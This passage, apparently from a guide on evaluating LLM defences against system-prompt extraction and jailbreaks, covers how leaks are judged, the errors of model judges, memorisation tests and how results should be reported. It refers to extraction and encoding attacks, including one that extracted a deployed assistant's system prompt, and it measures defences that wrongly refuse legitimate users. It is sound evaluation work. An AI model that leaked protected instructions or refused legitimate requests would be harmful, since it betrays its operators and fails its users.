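Other tests combine criteria. *PSM* (2025) counts a leak if either a text comparison or a model judging meaning finds one. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) uses a judge that counts fragments, paraphrases, encoded text and confidential values, such as passwords for other services, as leaks, and had people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Broad criteria miss fewer leaks but raise more false alarms, so results are easier to interpret when the tester reports exact copies and paraphrases separately.

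The answer may also be invented. *Just Ask* (2026) compared the system prompt it extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast with the version xAI published, and found a similarity in meaning of 0.89. The extracted text also included hard-to-guess details, such as the name of a subscription. The similarity score alone is harder to interpret, because system prompts for chat assistants tend to resemble one another. Scoring the extracted text against another company's prompt would provide a useful baseline.

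Cooper and colleagues turned their comparison with unseen passages into a formal test for memorised text. The test scores each passage by how likely the model is to produce it. With 99 unseen passages, a suspected passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than all of them. If the model had not been trained on the suspected passage either, that passage would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it would come first by chance only 1% of the time. Using 999 unseen passages would lower this error rate to 0.1%.

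The comparison passages must be new to the model. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the series that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They had to remove such quotations because they would have set the threshold too high and hidden real memorisation.

### Mistakes by model judges

Many tests use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

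TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose a defence leaks 5% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of leaks (TPR) but also flags 10% of responses that leak nothing (FPR). The measured leak rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 14%. False alarms account for 9.5 of those 14 percentage points, and they inflate the measured rate most when the defence rarely leaks. A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true leak rate, α.

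A judge's error rates may differ between systems. In another example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successful attacks on one system and raise false alarms on the other. Checking a judge once on a general sample is therefore not enough.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model judges of harmful content against 6,642 human labels. On a balanced subset, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly labeled 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's. In one comparison of attacks, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. That method generates many answers and counts a success if the judge flags any of them, so its false alarms accumulate.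 Using several judges did not reliably solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

These figures overstate the problem for ordinary answers because people labelled only answers that another model had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Judging a leak should also be easier than judging harm, because the judge can compare the answer with the protected text. This comparison helps most with copies and least with paraphrases. For paraphrases, people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it did not flag.

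### The cost to legitimate users

A system that refuses every query gets a perfect score on all three counts, so security results should be reported with the false positive rate. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measures how much each defence reduced attack success for every percentage point of legitimate requests wrongly refused. The reduction was 11.7 points for a simple reminder to the model, 6.3 for a method that marks the user's text as untrusted, and 2.9 for a defence with several layers, although the layered defence gave the strongest protection.

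The formula for clean results also applies to false positives. If a system refuses none of 250 legitimate queries, its true rate of wrongful refusals could still be 1.2%, or about 120 a day at 10,000 daily queries. The test queries should include legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as requests for exact wording.

Besides causing refusals, defences can make answers less useful through summaries and strict retrieval thresholds. To measure this, the tester can ask the system the same legitimate questions with and without the defence and compare how many it answers correctly.

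### What a test report should state

Few published reports contain enough information to judge a result. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None gave enough information to tell how much the trials depended on one another.

The clinic's report on an adaptive test might contain these invented entries:

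| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset and definition of a leak | 1,000 patient records; any copied or paraphrased fact about an identifiable patient |
| Attacker | Sees answers only; knows how the defence works |
| Trials | 20 separate attacks of 1,000 queries each |
| Prompt families | 12, of which the developers had never seen 4 |
| Success per query | 31 of 20,000 |
| Attacks with at least one leak | 0 after 10 queries, 1 after 100, 2 after 1,000 |
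| Coverage after 1,000 queries | 0.06% on average, 0.9% in the worst attack |
| 95% upper limit | 28% of further attacks of this kind |
| Same attacks without the defence | 18 of 20 obtained records |
| Scoring | Model judge; two people checked 200 flagged and unflagged answers; error rates given for each system |
| Legitimate use | 6 of 2,000 queries wrongly refused; correct answers fell from 91% to 89% |

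The upper limit counts each of the 20 attacks as one trial because the queries within an attack depend on one another. Treating all 20,000 queries as independent would give a much lower limit than the data justify.

The clinic should set the definition of a leak, the budgets and the acceptable rates before the test, so that nobody can choose the most flattering count afterwards. An independent tester can keep some prompt families secret for the next round. The report should also give the date and the exact versions of the model, filter and document store, because a change to any of them can alter the results.
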